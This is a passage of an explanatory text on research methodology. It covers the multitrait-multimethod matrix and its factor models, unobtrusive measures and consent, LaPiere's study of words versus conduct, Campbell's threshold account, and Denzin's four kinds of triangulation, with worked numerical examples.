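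The pattern of relations between traits was more consistent across raters. The 22 traits form 231 pairs. Campbell and Fiske listed the correlation for each pair in the students' ratings of themselves and in their teammates' ratings, and the two lists correlated .84. This high correlation could also reflect shared beliefs about which traits go together. If everyone believes that cheerful people are talkative, they will tend to rate both themselves and their teammates accordingly, and the pattern will be the same whether or not the belief is true.

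Campbell and Fiske thought these were the best personality ratings psychology could offer in 1959. In *The Method in Multitrait-Multimethod (MT-MM)*, Fiske (1997) described the matrix as part of the common methodology of research on individual differences, but he doubted that the results in published matrices had improved.

### Three explanations for disagreement

Two methods of measuring the same trait often give uncorrelated results. Campbell and Fiske offer three possible explanations: neither method measures the trait adequately, only one of them fails to measure it, or the trait is not a single thing. If an anxiety questionnaire does not correlate with sweat readings, for instance, people may be answering carelessly and the electrodes may be faulty. The questionnaire may be sound while the electrodes mostly respond to the heat of the room. Or worrying and sweating may be different reactions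 that people call by the same name.

The rest of the matrix can help researchers choose between these. A method that fails to measure its intended trait may measure another one, in which case it should correlate with other measures of that other trait. Borgatta found an example in 1955 when he compared how people behaved in groups with the conversations they invented for pictures of groups. People who gave many opinions in their invented conversations tended to disagree with others in real groups, and no other score from the pictures predicted disagreement as well. Campbell and Fiske say that a psychologist could treat this link as evidence of validity if there were a good theoretical reason for it. They are right to ask for the reason first, because some of the dozens of correlations in a matrix will be high by chance, and it is easy to invent an explanation afterwards.

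If the trait is not a single thing, there may be nothing wrong with either method, and the psychologist should change the concept. That is a useful discovery, but a psychologist who has spent years developing a questionnaire may favor this explanation because it doesn't fault the questionnaire. The explanation is more convincing when each method correlates with other measures of the narrower trait it is thought to measure. Before choosing any of the three explanations, the psychologist should check that the measures are reliable and that the people in the sample differ enough on the trait, since two measures of anxiety will not correlate much if everyone is calm.

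### Whether trait and method can be separated

What counts as method depends on the tester's purpose, and the correlations alone don't determine which variables are traits and which are methods. Campbell and Fiske illustrate this with Thorndike's data. They first treat social intelligence and mental alertness as the traits, and memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the methods. They then reverse the roles, making memory, comprehension and vocabulary the traits and social or abstract content the method. The correlations that had been evidence of method variance are now evidence of validity, and comprehension (.48) and vocabulary (.47) look reasonably valid.

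Even after deciding which factors are traits and which are methods, a tester still has to divide the variance between them, and early critics complained that the four criteria gave no way to do this. Campbell and Fiske had thought summary statistics premature because they wanted psychologists to improve their tests, not give them a final grade. Schmitt and Stults describe later attempts to divide the variance in *Methodology Review*. Critics also pointed out that the criteria rely on unstated assumptions that traits are unrelated to methods, that methods are unrelated to each other, and that a method affects every trait equally.

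One simple approach is to average the correlations in the matrix. Schmitt and Stults illustrate it with a 1980 study by King and colleagues, in which five raters, each counted as a method, judged people's performance on four dimensions. The average correlation was .42 for the same dimension and different raters, .52 for different dimensions and the same rater, and .29 when both differed. The usual calculation assigns .29 of the variance to a general factor, .23 (.52 − .29) to the raters' halo effects and .13 (.42 − .29) to the dimensions. The remaining .35 is random error and variance from any other source.

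The general factor is hard to interpret. The .29 may reflect performance, if some people really are good at every part of the job, or bias, if all five raters have heard the same gossip. Holzbach (1978) tried to remove halo from performance ratings by subtracting the effect of each rater's overall judgement. The average correlation between supervisors' ratings of different dimensions fell from .62 to .12. Schmitt and Stults object that this method treats everything the ratings have in common as error, including any real tendency for good workers to be good at several things.

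Campbell and Fiske had met the same problem in a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both words and pictures. The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that a general factor accounted for 61 per cent of the systematic variance. This factor could have reflected experience in industrial workshops or skill at multiple-choice questions, which both versions used. Campbell and Fiske concluded that it could not be interpreted until researchers added methods and traits that differed more.

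### The factor model and why it fails

From about 1970, psychologists tried to solve the problem with confirmatory factor analysis. A factor is an unobserved influence that several measures share. The researcher specifies in advance which factors affect which measures, and a computer looks for the values that best reproduce the observed correlations. In the standard model for the matrix, the score on trait i measured by method j is

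X_ij = a_ij T_i + b_ij M_j + E_ij

where T_i is the trait factor, M_j is the method factor and E_ij is what remains. The numbers a_ij and b_ij, called loadings, give the strength of each factor's effect on that measure. This is the sum of trait, method and error from earlier, except that the effects can now differ in size. Traits can be related to each other, and so can methods, but the model usually assumes that no trait is related to any method.

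The simplest version shows what goes wrong. Let the trait account for a share t of the variance in every measure and the method for a share m. Let any two traits correlate p and any two methods correlate q. The model then predicts three kinds of correlation:

- same trait, different methods: t + mq
- different traits, same method: tp + m
- different traits, different methods: tp + mq

King and colleagues observed .42, .52 and .29 for these. These values give three equations with four unknowns, so there is no single solution, and two of the possible solutions are very different.

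| | If the raters' biases are unrelated | If the dimensions are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Trait's share of variance (t) | .42 | .13 |
| Method's share of variance (m) | .23 | .52 |
| Correlation between traits (p) | .69 | 0 |
| Correlation between methods (q) | 0 | .56 |

Both columns reproduce the three averages exactly, as do any number of solutions in between. The dimensions of performance could account for three times as much of the variance in one solution as in another, and more data of the same kind would not show which solution is correct.

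In real data the loadings differ from measure to measure, which provides extra information for estimating the model, but often not enough. Kenny (2012), in *Multitrait Multimethod Matrix*, explains that the standard model has no unique solution if the loadings on each factor are exactly equal, or if the measures cannot distinguish two of the traits. Actual data are usually close to one of these conditions. The program may then fail to reach a solution, or it may report an impossible value, either a negative variance or a correlation above 1. Kenny cites a 1991 comparison by Marsh and Bailey in which the standard model gave improper solutions 77 per cent of the time. Using five or more traits or methods may help.

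A good fit does not guarantee sensible estimates either. Kenny applies the model to ratings of managers by their supervisors, their subordinates and themselves. The model reproduces the correlations very well, but several measures hardly load on the traits they are supposed to measure, and one has a negative loading, which taken literally means that its score goes down as the trait goes up.

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that the standard model fails even on simulated data that researchers built to fit it. Those data contain real trait and method effects, but fitting the model still doesn't reliably recover them, so problems with the data alone don't explain its failures.

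Many researchers therefore use more restricted models. One of these, the correlated uniqueness model, replaces method factors with correlations between the residuals of measures that share a method. In Marsh and Bailey's comparison, it gave proper solutions 98 per cent of the time. As Kenny explains, however, it assumes that different methods are unrelated. For the performance ratings above, that assumption selects the solution in which the trait's share is .42. The researcher gets a stable answer by assuming that the five raters do not share a bias, although whether they do is the main thing to find out before trusting their agreement.

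The choice of model can affect substantive disputes. Schimmack has criticised a model that Yoav Bar-Anan and Michelangelo Vianello used in 2018 for tests that infer people's attitudes from how quickly they sort words and pictures. Both sides appeal to the logic of the matrix, but they disagree about whether these tests need their own method factor. According to Marsh and colleagues, experts have not agreed on which model is best.

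### Adding and multiplying

All these models assume that method effects add to trait effects, and the invented matrix of 1959 has the same assumption built in. When the written test measures any two traits, their correlation is .26 to .29 higher than the average correlation when the test measures one and the teacher rates the other. When the teacher rates both, it is .46 to .49 higher. The increase is about the same for closely related traits as for barely related ones.

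Campbell and his colleague O'Connell reported in *Method Factors in Multitrait-Multimethod Matrices* (1967) that, in real data, sharing a method tends to multiply the correlation between two traits rather than add a fixed amount to it. Suppose two pairs of traits correlate .10 and .40 when measured by different methods. If a shared method adds .20, the correlations become .30 and .60. If it multiplies them by 1.5, they become .15 and .60. A multiplying method therefore has a large effect on correlations between related traits and almost none on those between unrelated traits.

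Kenny gives the equation for a model that works this way. The correlation between trait D measured by method 1 and trait F measured by method 2 is

r(D₁, F₂) = c(D₁) × c(F₂) × r(D, F) × r(1, 2)

where the two c terms allow for random error, r(D, F) is the correlation between the traits, and r(1, 2) is the similarity of the methods. If the method is the same, its similarity is 1 and the last term drops out. If the traits are unrelated, r(D, F) is zero, and no method can make them correlate.

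In the earlier interpretation, a shared method adds irrelevant variance, so the correlation of .51 within one method exaggerates how closely two traits are related, and the correlation of .22 across methods is a better guide. In 1982, Campbell and O'Connell suggested instead that using different methods dilutes the true relationship. If so, .22 understates it and .51 is the better guide.

The dilution account also creates a problem for the advice to choose methods that are as different as possible. According to the equation, two completely dissimilar methods would show no agreement about a trait even if both measured it. A psychologist who finds a low correlation between a questionnaire and sweat readings would then have to ask whether the measures are bad or the methods are just very different. Kenny reports that the additive model has generally worked better in the few comparisons of the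 two, and that the multiplicative model has its own estimation problems. The multiplicative pattern may hold for only some combinations of traits and methods.

The organisational psychologist Paul Spector goes further and doubts that a method has any general effect. In *Method Variance in Organizational Research*, he calls the belief that sharing a method automatically inflates correlations an urban legend. In *Method Variance*, he proposes instead that each measure has its own set of possible biases, which depend on what it measures as well as how. For example, two questionnaires that ask embarrassing questions might share a bias that a questionnaire about commuting does not have.

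Some of the evidence from 1959 supports Spector. In data from Carroll that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, people described their personalities both by rating themselves and by filling in an inventory. The inventory had a strong method factor, partly because it counted the same answers towards several traits, while the self-ratings had almost none. On Spector's view, researchers can't assume that two questionnaires share a bias, or that a questionnaire and an interview don't, so they still need a tool such as the matrix to find out.

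### An extended version of the criteria

Instead of trying to split each score into trait and method, Marsh and colleagues return to the original comparisons and make them more precise. Researchers measure each combination of trait and method with several questions, preferably at least three. They use factor analysis to estimate the correlations that would remain without random error, and check that the questions really do group together as intended. Then they apply the criteria to these corrected correlations, with a standard error for each comparison, so that they can test whether one average is reliably higher than another. This avoids most of the failures of the standard model because it has no separate trait and method factors to estimate. (Marsh and colleagues refer to five guidelines, but the fifth is a later addition. It compares the average size of the correlations between traits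 from one method to the next.)

They also treat the two sides of the matrix equally. Their example uses data on 18,047 eighth-grade students in Australia, Hong Kong, Slovenia and the United States. It has five school subjects in place of methods: mathematics, physics, chemistry, earth science and biology. The five traits are self-concept (how good students think they are at a subject), intrinsic motivation, extrinsic motivation, aspirations and achievement.

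Correlations between measures of the same trait in different subjects averaged .43. This was .28 higher than the average for different traits in different subjects, but only .04 higher than the average for different traits in the same subject. Students who felt confident in one subject tended to enjoy it and to feel confident in others, and these two tendencies were almost equally strong.

Treating both sides as equals exposes a trade-off. Self-concept in mathematics correlated .51 with self-concept in physics, and .35 with extrinsic motivation in mathematics. A researcher interested in self-concept will count the difference of .16 as evidence for its validity, while one interested in attitudes to mathematics will count it against the measures. The trade-off is more extreme for achievement, where scores in different subjects correlated between .68 and .82. This is excellent agreement about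 general achievement, but it makes it hard to claim that the biology test measures biology in particular.

The example also supports the suspicion that the effects of trait and subject do not simply add up. Self-concept correlated .58 with achievement in mathematics, but only .31 in physics and .29 in biology. A model that gives each trait and each subject one overall effect would not capture this difference.

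The extended version gives researchers better estimates of the correlations, but those correlations can still be interpreted in different ways. With averages of .43, .39 and .15, the earlier algebra allows the trait's share of the variance to be anywhere from .28 to .43, depending on whether the .15 is attributed to the traits or the subjects. The example is also limited in what it can show about methods, because every measure except achievement came from students' answers to the same kind of questionnaire. Students who wanted to appear keen could have exaggerated their confidence, enjoyment and ambitions in all five subjects, and a comparison between subjects would not reveal this. The researchers would need a second way of measuring motivation to detect it, such as teachers' ratings or a record of which courses the students later chose.

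## Unobtrusive measures and disagreement between words and conduct

A questionnaire about students' motivation is a reactive measure, which means that it changes what it measures because the students know someone is studying them. Their choice of courses is less reactive, because they don't make it to give a psychologist data. A student who wants to appear keen can easily tick "strongly agree", but he is unlikely to take a year of physics to impress a researcher.

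In *Unobtrusive Measures*, Webb and colleagues list five faults of interviews and questionnaires. Both intrude on the social setting that the researcher wants to describe. They create attitudes as well as measure them, since a person who has never thought about a tax may form an opinion when an interviewer asks about it. They draw people into roles those people don't normally play. They reach only people whom the researcher can find and who agree to take part. The answers depend partly on personal differences unrelated to the topic, such as a habit of agreeing with statements.

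Only the first three faults make a measure reactive. People who refuse an interview distort the sample rather than the answers, and someone who agrees with everything may do so outside the study too. But a second interview is likely to have all five faults again, so Webb and colleagues looked for measures that do not need the cooperation of the people being studied.

### Traces, records and observation

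They group these measures by the kind of data: physical traces, archives and observation. Physical traces come from erosion, when people wear something away, or from accretion, when they leave something behind.

*Unobtrusive Measures* illustrates erosion with the floor around an exhibit of hatching chicks at Chicago's Museum of Science and Industry. The museum had to replace the tiles there every six weeks, while tiles elsewhere lasted for years. This suggests that the chicks were popular, and no visitor had to remember or admit what he had enjoyed. But footsteps wear down the tiles whatever the reason for them. A child who hops about for ten minutes causes more wear than an adult who stands still, and tiles on the way to the exit would wear out even if nobody stopped to look at anything.

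For accretion, they describe an investigator who measured how much whisky people drank in an officially "dry" town by counting the empty bottles in ashcans. Residents had an obvious reason to lie to an interviewer, and counting bottles avoids that problem. But a careful drinker might take his empties elsewhere. The interview and the bottle count would then both be too low because people wanted to hide their drinking, so the two methods are less independent than they appear.

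Archives are records kept for purposes other than research. After television came to one community, library loans of fiction fell while loans of nonfiction did not change. A shrinking population is an unlikely explanation, because it should have reduced nonfiction loans too. Loan records omit the books that people buy, and they don't show whether anyone read the books they borrowed. Cheap paperback novels could have produced the same pattern if they had arrived at about the same time as television.

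In simple observation, the researcher watches without interfering. One study compared racial attitudes at two colleges by measuring how much Black and white students sat in separate groups in lecture halls. But students often sit with whoever they arrived with, so the seating may partly reflect who lives together.

In contrived observation, the researcher arranges the situation or hides equipment in it. French and Sutton (2011), in *Methods*, describe a study of hand-washing at a motorway service station. The researchers varied the messages displayed outside the toilets, while electronic sensors counted the people who went in and the uses of the soap dispensers. Nobody had to report their own hand-washing, so nobody could exaggerate it as they might on a questionnaire. But the count can't distinguish two people who each use the soap once from one person who uses it twice. Alcohol researchers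 have gone further and set up simulated bars, according to Lumen Learning's *Unobtrusive Measurement*. This gives them more control, though people may drink differently there than they would on a night out with friends.

### Why the book does not rank them above interviews

Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, quotes an account that the book began in an informal seminar at Northwestern, where inventing new measures became a game. Webb and colleagues wanted these measures to complement interviews because the two have different flaws, though the book's many ingenious examples can make it read as an argument for replacing interviews. They warn that the flaws of unobtrusive measures are serious. Harvey also quotes later writers who point out that researchers give up some control over what data they get, and that some constructs may have no unobtrusive measure. Worn tiles, for instance,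 show that people crowded around the chicks but not why.

Research on attitudes gives another reason not to rank unobtrusive measures higher, since a method that removes one bias can easily introduce a larger one. Many psychologists hoped to avoid dishonest answers by disguising the purpose of a test or by recording bodily reactions such as sweating and pupil size. Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, report that many of the bodily measures seemed to respond to arousal, whether or not the person liked the thing in question. They also cite a 1970 review by Louise Kidder and Campbell, in which the few studies that checked how well the tests predicted behaviour found that direct questions did better than disguised ones. These tests are not fully unobtrusive, since people know they are being tested, even if they don't know what for.

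Researchers therefore need a way to decide how much weight to give each measure. *Unobtrusive Measures* proposes a rule that gives more weight to measures that have little extraneous variation and whose biases are independent of one another.

An example with invented numbers shows why independent errors matter. Suppose an interview and a questionnaire each have an error variance of 1, and their errors correlate .8 because both depend on what people are willing to say. The average of the two has an error variance of 0.90. Adding a third self-report of the same kind reduces this only to 0.87. If the researcher instead adds a physical trace with an error variance of 2, whose errors are unrelated to those of the self-reports, the simple average of the three has an error variance of 0.62, even though the trace is the least accurate measure.

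The best weights in this example are 1 for the interview, 1 for the questionnaire and 0.9 for the trace. If the researcher considered only each measure's own accuracy, the trace would get 0.5. In practice, nobody knows these numbers exactly, and Webb and colleagues describe the rule as an ideal. For example, a researcher who assumes the bottle count is independent of interviews will give it too much weight if people who hide their drinking from interviewers also hide their bottles.

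### Consent

Researchers who use unobtrusive measures often don't ask people for consent, because asking reveals the study and can make the measure reactive. Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base* warns that this may violate people's right to privacy and certainly doesn't involve informed consent.

One reply, which Conjointly also gives, is that some information is public. This works well for floor tiles, which identify nobody. It works less well for bottles, even if the ashcans stand in the street, because a list of how many bottles each house threw away in a dry town could get people into trouble. A total for the whole town would still answer the investigator's question and would be much harder to use against anyone.

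Another reply is that useful research can justify some concealment, but the benefit has to be considerable if the researcher actively misleads people, as in a simulated bar. Lumen Learning notes that researchers must substantially justify any deception, direct or indirect, particularly to the review boards that approve research on people.

Researchers can also do less covert work. Conjointly suggests trying an indirect measure alongside direct ones, perhaps in a pilot study, to check whether it measures the same construct. People in the pilot could consent, but they might then behave differently from people who don't know about the study. None of these replies fully answers someone who objects to being studied without permission, even when no harm results. They make a stronger case for counting worn tiles than for following particular people.

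### LaPiere's hotels and restaurants

The best-known comparison of what people say with what they do raises the problems of both consent and interpretation. Richard LaPiere, an American sociologist, thought researchers were too quick to assume that questionnaire answers show how people will act. *Attitudes and Behaviour*, a lecture on his work, traces this concern to research he published in 1928. He had asked people in France and England whether they would accept non-white guests, and then looked at hotels' policies. People in England expressed more prejudice, and more hotels there excluded non-white guests, so the answers and policies agreed. But a policy is also a statement, so this did not show how hotels treated non-white guests who arrived.

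Between 1930 and 1932, LaPiere travelled widely in the United States with a young Chinese couple. American law at the time restricted Chinese immigration, and prejudice was common. The three visited 67 hotels, auto-camps and tourist homes, and 184 restaurants and cafés. Only one of these 251 establishments turned them away, an auto-camp that LaPiere described as "rather inferior". He judged that they received more than ordinary consideration in 72 of the restaurants and cafés.

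Six months after each visit, LaPiere sent the establishment a questionnaire that asked, "Will you accept members of the Chinese race as guests in your establishment?" He received 128 replies, from about half of the places. He also collected 128 replies from places the couple had not visited, in case the visit itself had affected the answers. *Attitudes and Behaviour* gives these counts:

| Reply | Places visited | Places not visited |
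|---|---|---|
| No | 118 | 113 |
| Not sure | 9 | 14 |
| Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 128 | 128 |

About 92 per cent of the visited places said they would refuse Chinese guests, and so did 88 per cent of those not visited. The visit therefore doesn't seem to explain the refusals.

Neither the couple nor the people who served them gave informed consent. This avoided one source of bias, because a hotel clerk who knew about the study might have been more polite than usual. LaPiere's presence may also have made staff more polite, though establishments served the couple 31 times when he was absent. *The Seminal Contribution of Richard LaPiere’s Attitudes vs Actions (1934) Research Study* (2010) considers the study relatively robust but impossible to replicate today.

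### Campbell's thresholds

In 1963, Campbell argued that LaPiere's results might not be the contradiction between words and conduct that they appear to be. As Ajzen and colleagues explain, he treated the written reply and the treatment of the couple as two signs of one underlying disposition, in this case prejudice against Chinese people. It is much easier to refuse an unnamed group by letter than to refuse two polite people standing at the desk.

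Each response has a threshold, and a person gives that response if his prejudice exceeds it. If the threshold is lower for refusing by letter than for refusing in person, there are four possible patterns. A person with a little prejudice might refuse only by letter, just as someone might clear a low fence but not a high one, while only a person with more severe prejudice would refuse both ways.

| By letter | In person | Meaning on Campbell's account |
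|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Refuses | Strong prejudice |
| Refuses | Serves | Moderate prejudice |
| Accepts | Serves | Little or no prejudice |
| Accepts | Refuses | Inconsistent |

The last pattern, turning a couple away in person but accepting them by letter, would be inconsistent because the person would have done the harder thing without doing the easier one. This assumes that the same prejudice governs both responses and that refusing by letter really is easier. Campbell called the more common mismatch, in which people refuse by letter but serve in person, pseudo-inconsistency.

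His argument also affects how researchers should interpret low correlations. In 1969, the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed studies comparing attitudes with behaviour and found that the correlations were rarely above .30 and often near zero. He questioned whether people have stable attitudes that influence both what they say and what they do. But two responses can depend on the same attitude and still hardly correlate if their thresholds are far apart.

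LaPiere's numbers provide an example. Suppose that the auto-camp that refused the couple was one of the 118 places that also refused by letter. Of the 128 places that replied, one then refused both times, 117 refused only by letter, and 10 did not refuse at all (counting "not sure" as no refusal). Nobody shows the inconsistent pattern, so these results fit Campbell's account perfectly. The correlation between the two responses is nevertheless

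(1 × 10 − 117 × 0)/√(118 × 10 × 1 × 127) = .03

This is a problem for Campbell and Fiske's test of convergent validity. They offered three explanations for a low correlation, and thresholds add a fourth, which is that both methods may measure the trait but divide people at very different points. Campbell and Fiske advised checking that people differ enough on the trait, but this check would not reveal the problem. Prejudice could vary widely and the correlation would still be low, because almost nobody refused in person.

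Campbell's account also doesn't require researchers to treat conduct as the true measure and the letter as a false one. Dockery and Bedeian (1989) say in *Attitudes versus actions* that people often misread LaPiere as showing a gap between attitudes and behaviour. They define a true attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, and place the gap between that tendency and what a questionnaire measures. Lee Sechrest, who wrote *Unobtrusive Measures* with Webb and Campbell, is closer to Campbell's view. Sechrest (2010) argues in *Not all attitudes are created equal* that researchers can infer attitudes only from behaviour, and that the dispute depends on whether saying something counts as behaviour. If it does, a letter and a welcome at the desk are both evidence, and neither is automatically better.

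### Does the account hold up?

LaPiere's study can't really test Campbell's account. Only a place that refused the couple in person could have contradicted it, and just one place did refuse them. The other 250 accepted the couple, so their behavior would have fit the account whatever they wrote. Campbell also decided which response was harder after the results were known. His choice is plausible, but without some independent evidence of difficulty, a researcher could explain almost any gap between words and conduct this way.

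Ronald Dillehay objected in 1973 that the study may not have compared two responses from the same person, because a waiter or desk clerk may have served the couple while the owner answered the letter. If so, the results provide little evidence about whether anyone's words matched his conduct, and the two responses don't reflect the single disposition that Campbell proposed.

The two responses also concerned different guests. The letter was about "members of the Chinese race", while the staff met a well-dressed couple who spoke unaccented English and usually had a white American with them. An owner could dislike the idea of Chinese guests in general but not object to these two. Other research suggests that such a mismatch can matter a great deal. According to *Attitudes and Behaviour*, a 1979 study by Davidson and Jaccard found that married women's attitudes to birth control correlated only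 .08 with whether they used oral contraceptives over the next two years. The correlation was .57 when the question was about using oral contraceptives during those two years.

In 2012, Howerton, Meltzer and Olson found a pattern like LaPiere's in requests to bed and breakfasts. Owners refused or ignored emails about a honeymoon more often when the sender appeared to be a man with a male partner than when he appeared to be heterosexual. There was no such difference for women. When the researchers telephoned, every establishment accepted, whatever the caller's apparent sexual orientation. This fits the idea that refusing is harder in a direct conversation. But the researchers telephoned different establishments from the ones they emailed, so they could not check whether the same owner would respond differently by email and by phone.

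Studies that follow the same people provide a better test. In a 1965 study by Lawrence Linn, female students said whether they would release photographs of themselves with a Black man to help improve race relations. Those who said no went on to sign very few releases, but only about half of those who had seemed very willing signed what they had promised. Paschal Sheeran's 2002 review found similar results for condom use, cancer screening and exercise. People who did not intend to do these things rarely did them, but 26 to 57 per cent of those who intended to do them failed to. Campbell's account predicts this imbalance, because promising is easier than acting.

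But other explanations predict it too. Many people who fail to act say they forgot, and Ajzen and colleagues report that people are much more likely to follow through if someone asks them when, where and how they will act. A supporter of Campbell could reply that a plan lowers the action's threshold by making it easier. But if "difficulty" includes everything that might prevent an action, including bad memory, the account explains much less.

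A stricter test of Campbell's account is to measure the disposition separately. If he is right, people who say yes but don't act should have weaker attitudes than people who say yes and act. Ajzen, Brown and Carvajal tested this in 2004 by asking people whether they would give money to a scholarship fund, first hypothetically and then with real payments. People who agreed to the hypothetical payment but refused the real one had attitudes to contributing that were no less favourable than those of people who agreed both times. Sheeran found much the same when he reanalysed data on exercise.

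This is the strongest evidence against Campbell, though it may not be decisive. If the attitude questions were as easy to answer favourably as the hypothetical one, the scores could have failed to separate moderate supporters from strong ones. Defending Campbell this way still requires finding a better measure and showing that it separates the two groups.

The most favourable evidence comes from Florian Kaiser and his colleagues, who studied 50 kinds of environmental behaviour in 2010 and 2015. They used a Rasch model, which gives each person a level of the disposition, θ, and each behaviour a difficulty, δ. The probability that the person performs the behaviour is

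P = 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ))

If a person's disposition θ equals a behaviour's difficulty δ, the probability that he does it is one half. It rises to .73 if θ is one unit higher and falls to .27 if θ is one unit lower. The model replaces Campbell's sharp thresholds with gradual ones, so someone may occasionally do a hard thing and skip an easy one. Suppose two behaviours differ in difficulty by three units and, for a given person, doing one doesn't change the chance of doing the other. He should then do only the harder one about once for every 20 times he does only the easier one. This ratio is the same at every level of θ, so researchers can test the model without knowing anyone's exact disposition.

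Kaiser's model predicted people's behaviour well enough for Ajzen and colleagues to call the results encouraging, but they want it tested on other kinds of behaviour besides environmental ones. They also point out that the model does not establish whether θ is an attitude, a value, an intention or a general tendency to behave in certain ways. A person who cycles to work, repairs his clothes and keeps the heating low may care about the environment, or he may be short of money. To tell these apart, researchers would have to check whether θ correlates more strongly with other measures of environmental concern than with income.

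## Denzin's four kinds of triangulation

A psychologist who is unsure whether a man cycles to work out of concern for the environment can look for another measure of that concern. In 1970, the American sociologist Norman Denzin argued that researchers could also bring in other observers, other theories, or other times and places, and he called all four approaches "triangulation". Mathison credits him with working out in detail how to triangulate, and textbooks still teach his list.

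### Why Denzin wanted more than one method

In *The Research Act*, Denzin complained that whole branches of sociology had each settled on a single method. Small-group researchers ran experiments, family sociologists used surveys, and researchers studying organisations relied on participant observation, joining in the daily life of the people they studied. Denzin thought that each method reveals different features of social life, so a sociologist who chooses a method has already made some assumptions about people. He was disagreeing with the sociologist Robert Merton, who had written that the logic of research is common to many sciences and has no sociological content of its own.

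Denzin's assumptions came from symbolic interactionism, the theory that people act on the meanings things have for them, and learn and revise those meanings by interacting with each other. He concluded that a study has to cover both what people think and what they do, while an attitude questionnaire covers only what they think.

Denzin's example was Howard Becker's research on marijuana users. Occasional smokers were afraid that nonusers would find the drug on them or notice that they were high. One regular smoker whose wife objected ended up smoking only when away from her. Denzin thought this showed how a person's attitude to the drug and his use of it both depend on the people around him. But Becker learned about both the attitudes and the conduct by interviewing people. The married man was describing his own habits, and he may have described them inaccurately. By Campbell's standard this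 is one method, with one set of flaws. A study can therefore satisfy Denzin's principle, which concerns how much of social life the study covers, without protecting against shared flaws.

### The four kinds in one hospital

Suppose a researcher wants to know why nurses leave a hospital. She starts with the hospital's resignation questionnaire, on which 65 per cent of nurses give pay as their main reason. The table shows what each of Denzin's kinds of triangulation could add.

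| Kind of triangulation | What the researcher varies | In the hospital study |
|---|---|---|
| Data, by time | When she collects the data | She asks the same nurses again a year later |
| Data, by place | Where she collects them | She compares several wards |
| Data, by person | Whom they come from | She also asks ward managers and nurses who stayed |
| Investigator | Who observes or interprets | An outsider repeats the personnel office's interviews |
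| Theory | The explanation she applies | She interprets departures with one theory about pay and another about exhaustion |
| Methodological, within-method | The version of one method | She adds two more sets of questions about pay to the questionnaire |
| Methodological, between-method | The method itself | She compares the questionnaire with payroll and staffing records |

Denzin also described multiple triangulation, in which a researcher combines several observers, theories, sources of data and methods in one investigation. (The labels vary between textbooks. Harvey (2012), in *Researching the Real World*, lists "method (or data)" and "methodological" as two separate kinds, so a reader who meets the word "methodological" has to check what the writer means by it.)

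### Other times, places and people

Campbell measured the same trait with different methods. A researcher who compares wards by giving the same questionnaire to different nurses keeps the method fixed instead, so flaws in the questionnaire can remain.

Suppose nurses leave only because of pay or a bad manager. Half of those who leave because of a manager write "pay" on the questionnaire, since they need a good reference. If the true share leaving over pay is 20, 30 and 40 per cent on three wards, the questionnaire will show 60, 65 and 70 per cent. The results agree closely, but each shows a majority leaving over pay when most left because of a manager. Results from thirty more wards would have the same fault.

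Asking the same nurses a year later is more useful, because by then most of them have new jobs and no longer need the reference. If far fewer now mention pay, the researcher has some evidence that the first answers were diplomatic. She can't be certain, because memories also change. A nurse who has often told friends about her awful manager may now exaggerate his part in her decision.

Disagreement between data collected at different times may also be a finding in itself. GCU's *Epistemic Issues, Part 2*, a university teaching guide, gives the example of nurses who speak badly of their jobs in an interview on a day when they have worked longer hours than usual. The guide connects this with the sociologist Aaron Cicourel, whose "indefinite triangulation" involves collecting data repeatedly to find out why people's accounts change, rather than which account is true.

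Asking different people helps only if they have different reasons to mislead. Ward managers also have a motive to blame pay, because they don't set it and nobody will hold them responsible for it. If managers and departing nurses agree that pay is the problem, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Nurses who stayed can tell the researcher something new. If 65 per cent of them also name pay as the worst thing about the job, pay alone doesn't explain who leaves. But she is then using them as a comparison group to test an explanation of leaving, not to check whether the questionnaire measures nurses' reasons accurately.

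Campbell and Fiske treated disagreement between two measures of one trait as a problem that researchers had to explain. In data triangulation, disagreement may not be a problem, because nurses on different wards may really leave for different reasons. The researcher therefore needs to decide beforehand whether she expects the sources to agree. Otherwise she can treat agreement as confirmation and disagreement as a discovery, and no result will count against her conclusion.

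### Other investigators

Suppose two researchers each read 100 interview transcripts and sort them into "pay" and "other". Both put 65 transcripts under pay, and they agree on 86 of the 100. If they had sorted at random in the same proportions, they would still have agreed on .65² + .35², or 54.5 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is

(.86 − .545)/(1 − .545) = .69

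where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no more than chance. This is a decent result, but it only shows that the two researchers interpret transcripts similarly. If a nurse told the interviewer that she was leaving for better pay when she was really escaping her manager, both researchers will put her under pay.

Having two people conduct separate interviews is a stronger check, especially if one works in the hospital's personnel office and the other comes from outside. Nurses may tell the outsider things they would not say to an employer. The interviewer's identity is then an irrelevant component that differs between the two sets of answers. Campbell and Fiske similarly recommended varying the observer's role, and later researchers treated individual raters as methods in a matrix. Investigator triangulation can therefore be a form of multiple operationism only if the investigators differ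 in a way that affects the data.

### Within-method and between-method triangulation

In within-method triangulation, a researcher uses several versions of one method. If she puts three sets of questions about pay in the same questionnaire, each nurse will answer all of them in one sitting, with the same wish for a good reference. Agreement between the answers is close to what Campbell and Fiske called reliability, meaning agreement between similar methods. She can use it to rule out an oddly worded question, but she learns little from it about whether nurses are being frank.

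Denzin himself warned that researchers delude themselves if they think five variations of one method give them five different kinds of triangulated data, because the flaws of the one method remain. By the formula for shared flaws, if the errors in any two variations correlate .5, averaging five of them leaves 60 per cent of the error variance of a single one, compared with 20 per cent for five methods with unrelated errors of the same size.

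Between-method triangulation, which combines different methods, is the closest of Denzin's kinds to multiple operationism. A nurse's wish for a reference might affect her answers to a questionnaire, but it can't affect the payroll. If pay is driving nurses out, those on low salaries for their experience should leave more often. If managers are the cause, departures should cluster under certain managers, whatever the nurses earn. The hospital's records have flaws too, since the hospital may put its newest managers in charge of wards that were already losing staff, but these flaws are quite unlike those of the questionnaire.

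Some later accounts divide within-method from between-method triangulation differently. The GCU teaching guide defines within-method triangulation as staying within either qualitative or quantitative research, and between-method triangulation as combining the two. On this definition, interviewing nurses and watching them at work is within-method, while interviewing them and giving them a numerical questionnaire is between-method. Classifying methods by whether they share flaws, which was Campbell's concern, would often give the opposite result. Interviews and questionnaires both depend on what nurses are willing to say, whereas observation depends on it much less. A researcher who follows the guide could therefore combine qualitative and quantitative data that have the same main flaw.

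### The missing second trait

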